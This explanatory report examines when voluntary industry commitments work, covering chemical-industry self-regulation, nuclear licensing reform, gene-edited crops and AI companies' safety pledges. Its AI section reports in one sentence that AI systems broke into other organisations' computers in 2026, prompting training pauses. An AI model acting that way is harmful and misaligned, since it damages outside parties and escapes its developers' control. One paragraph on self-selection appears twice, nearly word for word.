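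Volunteering may not remove the threat of a law completely. If a promise reduces the chance of a law from 50 to 30 per cent, and money spent keeping the promise won't count towards the law's requirements, the promise is worth only $2 million to the company. Companies can also volunteer for reasons unrelated to legislation. For example, seed developers consulted the FDA partly because their customers might otherwise have refused the crop.

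### When is it worth keeping?

A company gets much of the benefit of a promise when it signs but bears most of the cost later. It has a financial reason to keep the promise only if the gain from breaking it is smaller than the loss from being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught.

Suppose a company can save $2 million a year by breaking a promise. With a 10 per cent chance of being caught, it will keep the promise only if getting caught would cost more than $20 million. If inspectors raise the chance to 50 per cent, a cost of just over $4 million is enough. But if getting caught costs nothing, better inspections won't help, because the company can break its promise openly.

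The loss might be a fine, a lost customer or a renewed threat of legislation. The threat of legislation connects the two conditions. Suppose a company that breaks its promise has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, and the only consequence is that legislators return to the $10 million law. If the law then has a 50 per cent chance of passing, breaking the promise costs the company an average of $2.5 million, which is more than the $2 million it saves. If the law's chance falls to 10 per cent, the average cost falls to $500,000, and a company that signed in good faith may stop complying even though its managers and its views haven't changed.

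### Free riders and companies with something to hide

When a law threatens several companies, each would like the others to pay for preventing it. Suppose ten identical companies each face a 50 per cent chance of a law that would cost them $10 million, so each expects to lose $5 million. They can prevent the law by making cuts that cost $18 million in total. Split equally, this is $1.8 million each, but any one company would do better if the other nine paid for all of it.

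Companies could keep dropping out until four were left, each paying $4.5 million. Those four would have a reason to stay, because if one left, the other three would have to pay $6 million each, more than they expect the law to cost, and the agreement would collapse. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, similarly found that in an industry threatened with an emissions tax, a subgroup of companies still has an incentive to take part even though others free ride.

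The six free riders get an unfair advantage, but the agreement still delivers the cuts. People downstream care about the total pollution in the river, not about which factories reduced it. This reasoning doesn't carry over to DNA synthesis, where one company that doesn't screen can supply a dangerous customer. The agreement also depends on how likely a law is. If the chance of a law fell to 10 per cent, the ten companies together would expect to lose only $10 million, so they wouldn't spend $18 million to prevent the law even if they shared the cost equally.

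*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two problems besides free riding. One is adverse selection, in which the companies with the worst records most want to join. The other is moral hazard, in which companies make less effort once membership protects them from criticism.

Suppose a campaign against a company would cost it $5 million, and that joining a voluntary programme costs $200,000 a year and halves the chance of being targeted. A dirty company with a 20 per cent chance of being targeted joins, because membership reduces its expected loss by $500,000. A clean company with a 2 per cent chance stays out, because membership would reduce its expected loss by only $50,000. Customers who assume that companies with the programme's logo are cleaner than average would then be wrong.

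### A race in which teams can punish broken promises

Competition can make restraint even harder, because a careful company may lose the whole market. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two teams to build a dominant AI system. In the model, safety precautions cost money and slow a team down, but skipping them risks a disaster that destroys everything the team has won.

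Suppose the prize is worth $100 million for each year that the race would take at the careful speed. A team that cuts corners goes 1.5 times as fast, but if it wins it has a 50 per cent chance of a disaster. Ignoring the smaller costs and earnings along the way, each team can expect the following average gain, in millions of dollars a year:

| | The other team is careful | The other team cuts corners |
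|---|---|---|
| This team is careful | 50 | 0 |
| This team cuts corners | 75 | 37.5 |

Two careful teams finish together and share the prize, getting $50 million each. If only one team cuts corners, it wins the whole prize 1.5 times as quickly but keeps it half the time, so it averages $75 million. Cutting corners therefore pays better whatever the other team does. But if both do it, they get $37.5 million each, less than if both had been careful.

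The model produces this conflict only for a middle range of risks, which at this speed runs from a 33 to a 78 per cent chance of disaster. At lower risks, two teams that cut corners do better than two careful ones. At higher risks, the model predicts that teams will choose to be careful without any regulation.

Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other to take precautions. A team that intends to keep its promise takes them only if its rival has promised too. Refusing to promise therefore no longer earns a team $75 million, because the other team will also skip precautions. A team could still promise and then cheat, so the promise works only if the punishment for cheating cuts the $75 million to less than $50 million. In the model, either the betrayed team or an outside authority punishes the cheat by slowing it down. A team that openly refuses to promise is not punished.

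Han and colleagues argue for this arrangement because regulators may not know how risky a new technology is. A penalty for everyone who skips precautions could hold back useful work if the risk turned out to be low. But the model counts only the teams' own gains and losses, and a disaster in a real race could hurt people who had no share in the prize. The "low-risk" cases might therefore look quite different to the public. The arrangement goes beyond an ordinary voluntary commitment, since companies choose whether to sign but face a penalty if they sign and then cheat. They describe it as closer to regulation enforced by law.

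### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The company later had a leak at its pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry, including companies that had never had a serious accident. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Industry polls found that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

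The chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join. This fits a pattern in Jennifer Nash's survey of trade associations' environmental codes. She found such codes in industries that the public considered untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control.

Responsible Care had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, such as preparing for emergencies and reducing waste. The codes specified what companies should work on but not how much they had to achieve. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

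Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody from outside had to check. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox published their study in 2000. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limits how far rival companies can go in punishing one another.

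The second condition suggests that such a programme would fail, since a company was unlikely to be caught and had little to lose if it was. But there were also serious reasons to think it might work. Chief executives might be embarrassed to fall behind their peers, as nuclear executives were at their industry's meetings. Managers might come to see following the codes as part of doing their job properly. Companies could also learn from one another how to cut waste, which sometimes saves money. The association held thousands of meetings a year at which any of this might have happened.

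### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested the two views with data on 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. Large American plants are required by law to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the EPA. The researchers weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the emissions expected from a plant of its size in the same industry.

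Larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members, presumably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to be members, as the theory of adverse selection predicts.

Members did not improve faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler analyses, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50 per cent over the period, so an association could have claimed success by citing only its members' progress, even though non-members improved at least as fast.

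After 1990, members of Responsible Care kept improving at about their old rate, while the rest of the industry began improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have made campaigners and regulators pay more attention to non-members. If so, it did some good, mostly among companies that hadn't joined.

### How self-selection misleads

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so comparing members with non-members can overstate or understate its effect. Suppose that without the programme, well-run plants would cut pollution by 10 per cent and badly run plants would cut nothing, and that joining adds 5 percentage points to any plant's cut. If only the well-run plants join, members cut pollution by 15 per cent and non-members cut nothing, so the programme's effect looks three times as large as it is. If only the badly run plants join, members cut 5 per cent and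 non-members cut 10 per cent, so the programme appears to make pollution worse.

Comparing members of a voluntary programme with non-members can mislead, because plants choose whether to join. Suppose well-run plants would cut their emissions by 10 per cent without the programme, badly run plants would cut nothing, and joining adds 5 percentage points to either group's cut. If the badly run plants join because they want help, members cut 5 per cent and non-members 10 per cent, so a useful programme looks harmful. If the well-run plants join because they expect to meet the standard easily, members cut 15 per cent and non-members nothing, so the programme looks three times as effective as it is.

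In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their work on Responsible Care, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raise this objection to the first study. They also criticise its data on changes in production. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20 per cent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

The researchers therefore looked for influences on a company's decision to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose Dow Chemical is under pressure from local regulators to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, and membership covers all of its plants, including one in Louisiana. The Louisiana plant then becomes a member for a reason unrelated to how well it is run. This method works only if Dow doesn't use what it learns in New Jersey to clean up in Louisiana, so the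 researchers tested that assumption statistically.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), the published version of the study, covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. In it, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside it. Average pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so an increase that large would offset more than three years of average reductions.

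The exact figure is less certain than it sounds. The draft used a somewhat smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. It found no average reduction, and only some versions of the analysis showed an increase, of 7 to 9 per cent. Two research teams using different methods agree that Responsible Care didn't reduce its members' pollution in the 1990s, but the evidence that it made pollution worse is weaker.

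### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examines 2,963 plants over the same years and estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent.

This estimate also depends on an outside reason for companies to join, in this case pressure from regulators over pollution. The researchers had to assume that this pressure doesn't affect accidents directly, but it might if a company replaces an old, leaking unit to reduce its emissions and the new unit is also less likely to explode. When they instead matched members with non-members that looked similar in the data, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still have saved about $180 million a year.

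If a programme reduces accidents but not pollution, one plausible explanation is that companies have more reason of their own to prevent accidents. An explosion destroys a company's equipment, injures its staff and attracts reporters, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people and may go unnoticed. A company that already wants to avoid explosions can use good advice from its competitors without being forced to.

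### What happened when outsiders came to check

In 2002 the chemical association announced that every member would have to hire an accredited outside auditor. All members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. This looked like the remedy the early research had called for. In 2013 Gamper-Rabindran and Finger still cautioned against relying on programmes without independent certification.

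The audits seem to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in emissions at members' plants after certification became compulsory in 2005 with the change at other plants, and found no discernible average effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

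*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, an earlier draft) explains that a certificate shows that a company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals. The auditors did not check emissions, and a company can choose modest goals and still pass.

Government rules covered 13 per cent of the activities in Responsible Care in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002. An auditor checking that a company followed the codes was therefore mostly checking that it did what the law already required. The figures also suggest that the voluntary programme did not prevent regulation for long.

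Certification may have worked better under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also requires outside audits. Vidovic and colleagues reviewed the research, and the two studies they consider most systematic both found that certified facilities cut pollution more than others. Another study found no link between certification and lower emissions. An outside audit is therefore not enough by itself, and what the auditor examines probably matters a great deal.

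### Government programmes and the 33/50 dispute

Governments run voluntary programmes too. In *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*, Mazurek counted 42 initiatives that the EPA and industry associations had developed at the US federal level since 1988. In one of the best known, the 33/50 programme, the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals by 33 per cent and then by 50 per cent. The programme ended in 1995.

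Emissions from participants in the 33/50 programme fell, but economists disagree about why. In the chemical industry, pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year at plants of all types, so a five-year programme there could have reported a cut of 18 per cent without changing anything. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna concluded in 2007 that only a very small percentage of the change in participants' emissions was due to 33/50. Others, including Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam in 2008, judged the programme effective. Vidovic and colleagues list several studies on each side, so it is not settled whether 33/50 worked.

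The EPA said that participation in 33/50 was "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008), meaning that companies that joined would get no relief and those that refused would get no extra scrutiny. If companies believed this, the first condition suggests that the programme would mainly have attracted those that could join cheaply, such as companies already planning the cuts. Such self-selection makes a programme look more effective than it is.

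Other programmes have used stronger incentives. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) mention a Mexican programme in which companies can delay inspections and possible fines by being certified as clean. They add that regulators in Japan and Europe can encourage companies to join by threatening stricter rules. The EPA's later Performance Track programme offered members less frequent reporting and faster reviews of some permits. Such rewards encourage companies to join, but they can also reduce the scrutiny that would reveal whether members keep their promises.

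### Which companies follow through?

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether a commitment to self-regulate led American industrial facilities to comply better with the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

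This second finding suggests that a pledge may not reform the worst companies, since they may sign it and carry on as before. Regulators might still reasonably give more freedom to companies with good records.

Short and Toffel also found that companies were more likely to follow through if they had committed themselves without an explicit threat of sanctions. This is consistent with Segerson and Miceli's account, in which companies volunteer because of a threat, since a threat can make a company sign without making it want to do the work. A company that signs to end a dispute with a regulator has what it wanted once it signs. Steady inspection, by contrast, continues after the company has signed and makes a broken promise more likely to be discovered.

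The finding could also be partly due to regulators being more likely to threaten companies that are already in trouble, which might have found it harder to improve with or without a threat. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

### Which features go with real change?

Andrew King, who carried out the first Responsible Care study with Lenox, later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes share three features. They discipline members with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. They also evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often using outsiders, and give members a forum to revise the rules.

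The strongest evidence is that voluntary programmes work better when companies face outside pressure. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had no penalties and didn't reduce its members' pollution. Short and Toffel found that companies followed through on their commitments better where regulators were watching. The nuclear operators' programme, INPO, was backed by a regulator and also seems to have changed how its members behaved. But nuclear and chemical companies differ in many other ways, and the evidence for outside pressure comes from several imperfect studies with similar findings.

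Support for independent checking is more mixed. King and Lenox argued that programmes need "informed outsiders" who can investigate a company and impose penalties without having a stake in the result. Responsible Care's auditors were outsiders, and the later studies found no benefit. This doesn't refute the argument, because the auditors looked mainly at management systems and did not test whether companies had cut their pollution. A company can therefore truthfully advertise an independent audit that gives the public very little information.

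A measurable target should also help, because it is hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise to make "ongoing" reductions. This follows from the second condition, but the evidence is weak. The 33/50 programme had numerical targets, and researchers still disagree about whether it worked.

Researchers could study these programmes only because a law made American plants publish their emissions. King and Lenox note that the chemical industry is among the most closely measured in the country, and that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

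## Can binding rules fail too, by stifling the technology?

Some binding rules cost companies so much that they can stop a technology from spreading, though others, such as a law that makes chemical plants publish their emissions, cost fairly little. Critics of regulation usually give two examples of rules that did such harm. They argue that safety rules made American nuclear power unaffordable, so the country burned more coal and gas, and that regulators and courts held back genetically modified crops that could have saved children's sight and lives.

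Harms like these are easy to overlook, because nobody can name the victims. Suppose a set of safety rules prevents reactor accidents that would have killed one person a year on average. The rules also make a planned reactor too expensive, so the company builds a coal plant whose smoke kills 20 people a year. The rules lead to 19 more deaths a year, but newspapers don't report on reactors that were never built. Officials are also probably more likely to lose their jobs for allowing an accident than for blocking a useful plant.

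This argument is strong if the rules really caused the high costs, and if cheaper rules would have protected people about as well.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

American reactors became more expensive to build as companies gained experience, whereas most technologies get cheaper. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined the costs of 107 American plants. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost of building a given amount of capacity more than doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four most common designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

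They then divided the cost of one common design into 61 parts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering work, supervisors' pay and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase. The reactor design had stayed the same, but building it took far more planning and supervision. A Department of Energy cost database lists the growing number of safety rules as a cause, along with companies' reactions to those rules, poor planning and low morale.

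The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites the 72 per cent figure and writes that most observers attribute the rising labour costs to regulation. Those observers may be right, but the figure doesn't prove it, because a supervisor costs the same whether she is checking a weld against a new standard or resolving a scheduling conflict between two crews.

Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure the effect of safety rules more directly for one part of the plant, the containment building. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute the increase to three causes:

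- about 30 per cent to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting work on the site;
- about 40 per cent to crews working more slowly for other reasons;
- about 30 per cent to research and development, including a new design.

The estimate that safety rules caused 30 per cent of the rise in cost covers only the materials and labour for the containment building, not nuclear power as a whole. That building made up 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. The estimate may be too low even for the building, because the new reactor was designed partly for safety. It can cool itself in an emergency with less help from its operators, but it needs a steel shell five times as thick.

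Some of the waste had little to do with safety. In one survey, workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashing schedules. Relaxing safety standards would not have fixed the shortage of tools. More recently, crews at two sites in Georgia and South Carolina placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

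### What it costs to change a rule in mid-construction

A rule costs much more if it arrives when a plant is half built. Suppose a regulator decides that reactors need stronger pipe supports, which would add $20 million to the cost of a new plant. A company that has already borrowed and spent $1 billion on its reactor has to pay for the supports and also for the following:

- $30 million to redesign the pipes and tear out finished work;
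- $60 million for supervisors and idle crews during a six-month delay, at $10 million a month;
- $50 million in interest on the $1 billion over those six months, at 10 per cent a year.

The supports now cost $160 million, eight times as much, and make the plant no safer than if the company had included them from the start. If the company expects more changes, it may also hire extra engineers to prepare for them or wait before starting the next stage.

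This happened to many American plants at once. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, about a third of the country's reactors were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, and their costs rose sharply. The institute, which supports nuclear power, writes that the United States stopped building plants as a result.

The accident can't be the whole explanation, because American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before it happened. Eash-Gates and colleagues also cite research showing that costs were rising both before and after the accident. Rules may still have contributed, since the NRC was making its construction standards more detailed during the 1970s.

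The regulator also had good reasons to act after the accident, which had shown that small faults and poor training could melt a reactor's fuel. People living near unfinished plants would face that danger for decades. A sensible compromise is to make companies fix serious hazards immediately and apply smaller improvements only to plants they haven't started building.

### Did costs rise everywhere?

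*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that costs rose much less in many places outside the United States, and fell in some countries and periods. South Korea is the usual example of a country where they fell. The researchers concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. This matters because American rules couldn't be the main cause of rising costs if costs rose wherever reactors were built.

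Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, charged that the original paper used selectively chosen data and ignored problems with the French figures. They also objected to its use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest by treating a reactor as if it were built in one night. In the pipe supports example, this would leave out $50 million of the $160 million.

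The objection about interest is a good one, but it doesn't remove the contrast between countries. Leaving out interest understates costs most in the countries that build most slowly, and American plants had some of the worst delays. A bigger problem is that few independent organisations have checked the costs reported from South Korea, Japan and China, as Eash-Gates and colleagues point out.

Japan's nuclear costs stayed roughly stable between 1980 and 2011, according to one study, which partly credits supportive government policies. But for most of that time Japan left preparations for severe accidents voluntary, and the period ended with the Fukushima disaster. We don't know how much Japan saved by keeping these preparations voluntary, but its stable costs don't show that it regulated nuclear power well.

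In France, the cost of nuclear plants fell when the same firm built several of the same model. Researchers have linked rising costs in the United States to the lack of standard designs and to plants being owned by many different utilities. A country can standardise its reactors without weakening any safety rule.

### The United States rewrites its nuclear rules

American politicians of both parties now think nuclear regulation is too slow. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act to modernise licensing. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) reports that the Act also reduced licensing fees and offered prizes for new technology.

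President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with an executive order that gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. According to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the NRC must decide on new reactors within 18 months and on extending the life of existing ones within 12, and it must consider economic and national-security benefits alongside safety. The order also told the NRC to replace the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer. It set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050, and suggested that the NRC's fees and timelines served to "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development".

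In March 2026 NRC officials said they were on target to have the new rules ready by the 23 November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The NRC had finished several by then or soon afterwards. In March it also completed Part 53, a new licensing framework that Congress had required in an earlier law. In October it finished a rule that lets companies reuse safety data from reactors that the energy or defence department has already authorised. In November it published stricter timetables for hearings in which opponents challenge a licence. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC dropped a proposal to limit when non-lawyers could represent those opponents.

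But by September the NRC had scheduled some of the most important changes for after the deadline. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists final rules on security and very small reactors for January 2027, and those on radiation protection and reactor licensing for February.

### Is the regulator still independent?

The reforms have revived the old argument about dual mandates, because the president has set a growth target and told the NRC to weigh economic benefits. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance explains that another order, from February 2025, also requires the NRC to submit its rules to the White House, which reviews those it considers significant.

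The new deadlines also affect the NRC's incentives. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that the order enforces the deadlines by limiting the fees the agency can recover. The NRC therefore has a financial reason to finish a review on time, but none to spend longer on a doubtful design.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has fewer experienced people to do the reviews. "The people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks," Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. A shortage of experts was one reason the Federal Aviation Administration failed to understand the 737 MAX.

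Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists fear that the rule on reusing data could let reactors bypass independent civilian review. The NRC replied that it would still do its own reviews, and it added a section to the rule confirming that safety standards had not changed. This reply is reasonable, but the independence of those reviews depends on whether the NRC keeps enough staff to challenge the other departments' engineers.

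On 17 November the NRC also published a rule that reduces the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who doubted the Fermi reactor in 1956 and later warned about emergency cooling. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It will no longer regularly review the NRC's safety research, and it will lose its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

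The committee's chairman spoke favourably of the rule, and experts who skip routine cases may have more time for unusual ones. But the NRC estimates total savings of only $16.1 million, while Eash-Gates and colleagues in 2020 put the cost of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia at $25 billion. Limiting the committee can do very little to make reactors cheaper, and it removes some of the outside scrutiny that the Atomic Energy Commission once tried to avoid.

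The changes have support in Congress. In November the House passed a bill on the committee's role, along with other nuclear measures (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). Two of the other measures passed with at most three votes against. The NRC has already approved some projects faster, but it is too early to know whether the new reactors will be affordable. If much of the cost comes from badly organised building sites, quicker licences will solve only part of the problem.

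### Who delayed Golden Rice?

Golden Rice is the best-known example of a crop that might have saved lives if farmers had been able to grow it sooner. Scientists modified it to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* cites World Health Organization figures that a lack of vitamin A blinds up to 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within 12 months.

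Two research institutes in the Philippines spent two decades developing Golden Rice. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States gave it positive food safety evaluations, and in 2021 the Philippine government granted a permit for commercial growing. Greenpeace and other opponents went to court, and the Court of Appeals in Manila revoked the permit, citing "conflicting scientific views". It banned commercial growing until the government agencies submitted proof of safety.

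The delay in growing Golden Rice is responsible for only part of the blindness caused by a lack of vitamin A. Suppose this deficiency blinds 1,000 children a year in one country. If a fifth of the families at risk would eat Golden Rice, and it would prevent half the cases among their children, 100 children lose their sight for each year of delay. This is a terrible loss, but it is a tenth of the total. A fair estimate would also consider how many children could get vitamin A in other ways.

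The delay also had several causes. The scientists needed time to develop the rice, activists attacked at least one test field, and a court overruled the regulators after they had approved it. Consumers might also have been slow to accept it. A study described in Crop Biotech Update's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) links people's willingness to accept the rice to how well others communicate about it and how easily they think they could get it.

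Some opponents argue that the real problem is poverty. The farmers' network MASIPAG makes this argument about another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc, in Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*. Poverty is one reason children eat badly, but a government can raise incomes and allow better rice at the same time.

The same article refers to Supreme Court rulings that exposed flaws in the country's biosafety rules. Regulators approved the iron-and-zinc rice anyway, and MASIPAG wants them to suspend it. Weak rules, like strict ones, can therefore hold back a crop, because a developer can't rely on a permit that a court may cancel.

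### Europe changes its rules on gene-edited plants

The European Union wrote its main law on genetically modified crops in 2001, when scientists usually modified a plant by adding a gene from another organism. They can now edit a plant's own genes, sometimes making only a small change that ordinary breeding could have produced. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law covered these newer methods too, so even a small edit needed full authorisation.

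The EU adopted new rules in June 2026. They will apply from July 2028, according to the European Commission, ten years after the court's ruling. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* explains that the new law looks at the finished plant instead of the method used to make it:

- If a plant has only a few changes, of a kind that breeding could also have produced, the law will treat it like a conventional plant once regulators have confirmed this. Its seed must carry a label.
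- If a plant has more extensive changes, it will still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and full labelling.
- If scientists edited a plant to tolerate weedkiller or make its own insecticide, it can't qualify for the lighter treatment, however small the edit.

*New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), published on Verfassungsblog, a website for legal scholars, calls this the EU's most radical change to its rules on modified organisms in three decades and describes the old rules as "investment-choking".

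Relaxing a rule carelessly can also leave companies unsure what the law will be. England tried to move faster on gene editing, but a court found that the government had acted unlawfully. Officials had repeatedly misadvised the minister about his legal powers, so he didn't know he could consider stronger labelling rules. Organic farmers had complained that without labels they would struggle to keep gene-edited crops out of their products. The Ecologist's *Gene editing regulations ruled unlawful* reports the judgment, and one of the magazine's former editors led the case.

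### Who can afford an expensive approval?

The cost of getting a crop approved matters most to small developers. Suppose approval costs $40 million. A large company that expects to sell modified maize seed for 20 million hectares needs to earn only an extra $2 a hectare to recover that cost. A university with a disease-resistant cassava suited to 100,000 hectares would need an extra $400 a hectare, so it will probably never release the crop, even if the plant is safe.

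The large company then faces fewer competitors, as Stigler's theory of entry barriers predicts. Crops for poor farmers are especially likely to suffer, because the public institutes that often develop them have little prospect of earning the money back.

A government can reduce this problem without abandoning safety checks. It can pay for tests of crops that have little commercial value or, as the EU now plans to do, ask for less evidence when a change is small. Large companies would still have some advantages. Companies can patent many of the new plants, so the EU also added safeguards against market concentration, including farmers' right to save and replant seed.

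### Too many rules, bad rules or no rules?

There is better evidence that the rules were badly designed than that there were too many or that there should have been none, though critics sometimes treat high costs as proof of any of these claims. Changing a reactor's requirements during construction made companies pay for the same work twice. Europe's old law could require as much evidence for a tiny genetic edit as for a gene from another species. Older American licensing rules were designed around reactors cooled by ordinary water, so they suited new types poorly. Part 53 instead lets a company choose how to show that its design meets a safety goal.

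It is harder to show that there were too many rules. A rule that adds $50 million to the cost of a reactor is worth having if it prevents more than $50 million of harm, and Eash-Gates and colleagues measured only the costs. Some rules were clearly unnecessary. The NRC recently removed several that duplicated other legal requirements. But the number of rules is a poor measure of how well they protect people. Before Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry had many regulations, yet its standards for training operators were too weak.

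There is almost no support for having no rules. Hausman attributed the good safety record of competitive nuclear plants partly to a regulator that could shut them down. The absence of rules also doesn't guarantee that a technology will spread. The Genetics Institute couldn't get a permit in Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA, and later moved to Cambridge, which had such rules.

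## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Badly designed rules can do a lot of harm, so AI companies' promises would be valuable if kept. The largest developers can show that they have done much of what they promised in 2023, such as testing new models and publishing reports about them. Their record is worse on the promise that could cost them most, which is to stop work on a model they can't make safe. Several have weakened that promise, although OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 after their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers.

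AI companies have made four main sets of joint promises since 2023:

| Commitment | Companies | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, later 16 | Test models before release, share information about risks, protect models from theft, label AI-made images and sound |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, set limits on risk, and stop if a model would exceed them |
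| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | At least 10 | Use common methods to assess risk, and warn others early about serious incidents |

### Scoring the 2023 promises

President Biden's White House secured the first set of voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined the following year. xAI, one of the five main American developers, did not sign. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the commitments, said in 2026 that the White House had recognised from the start that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough" (Sanger, 2026). Biden therefore also issued an executive order. President Trump later cancelled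 the order, but the companies' promises stayed in place.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

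The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent. The averages for each promise varied even more:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made images and sound | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
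| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who find faults | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The labelling score is higher than it should be because half of the companies didn't make image or sound models and got most of the points without doing anything. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

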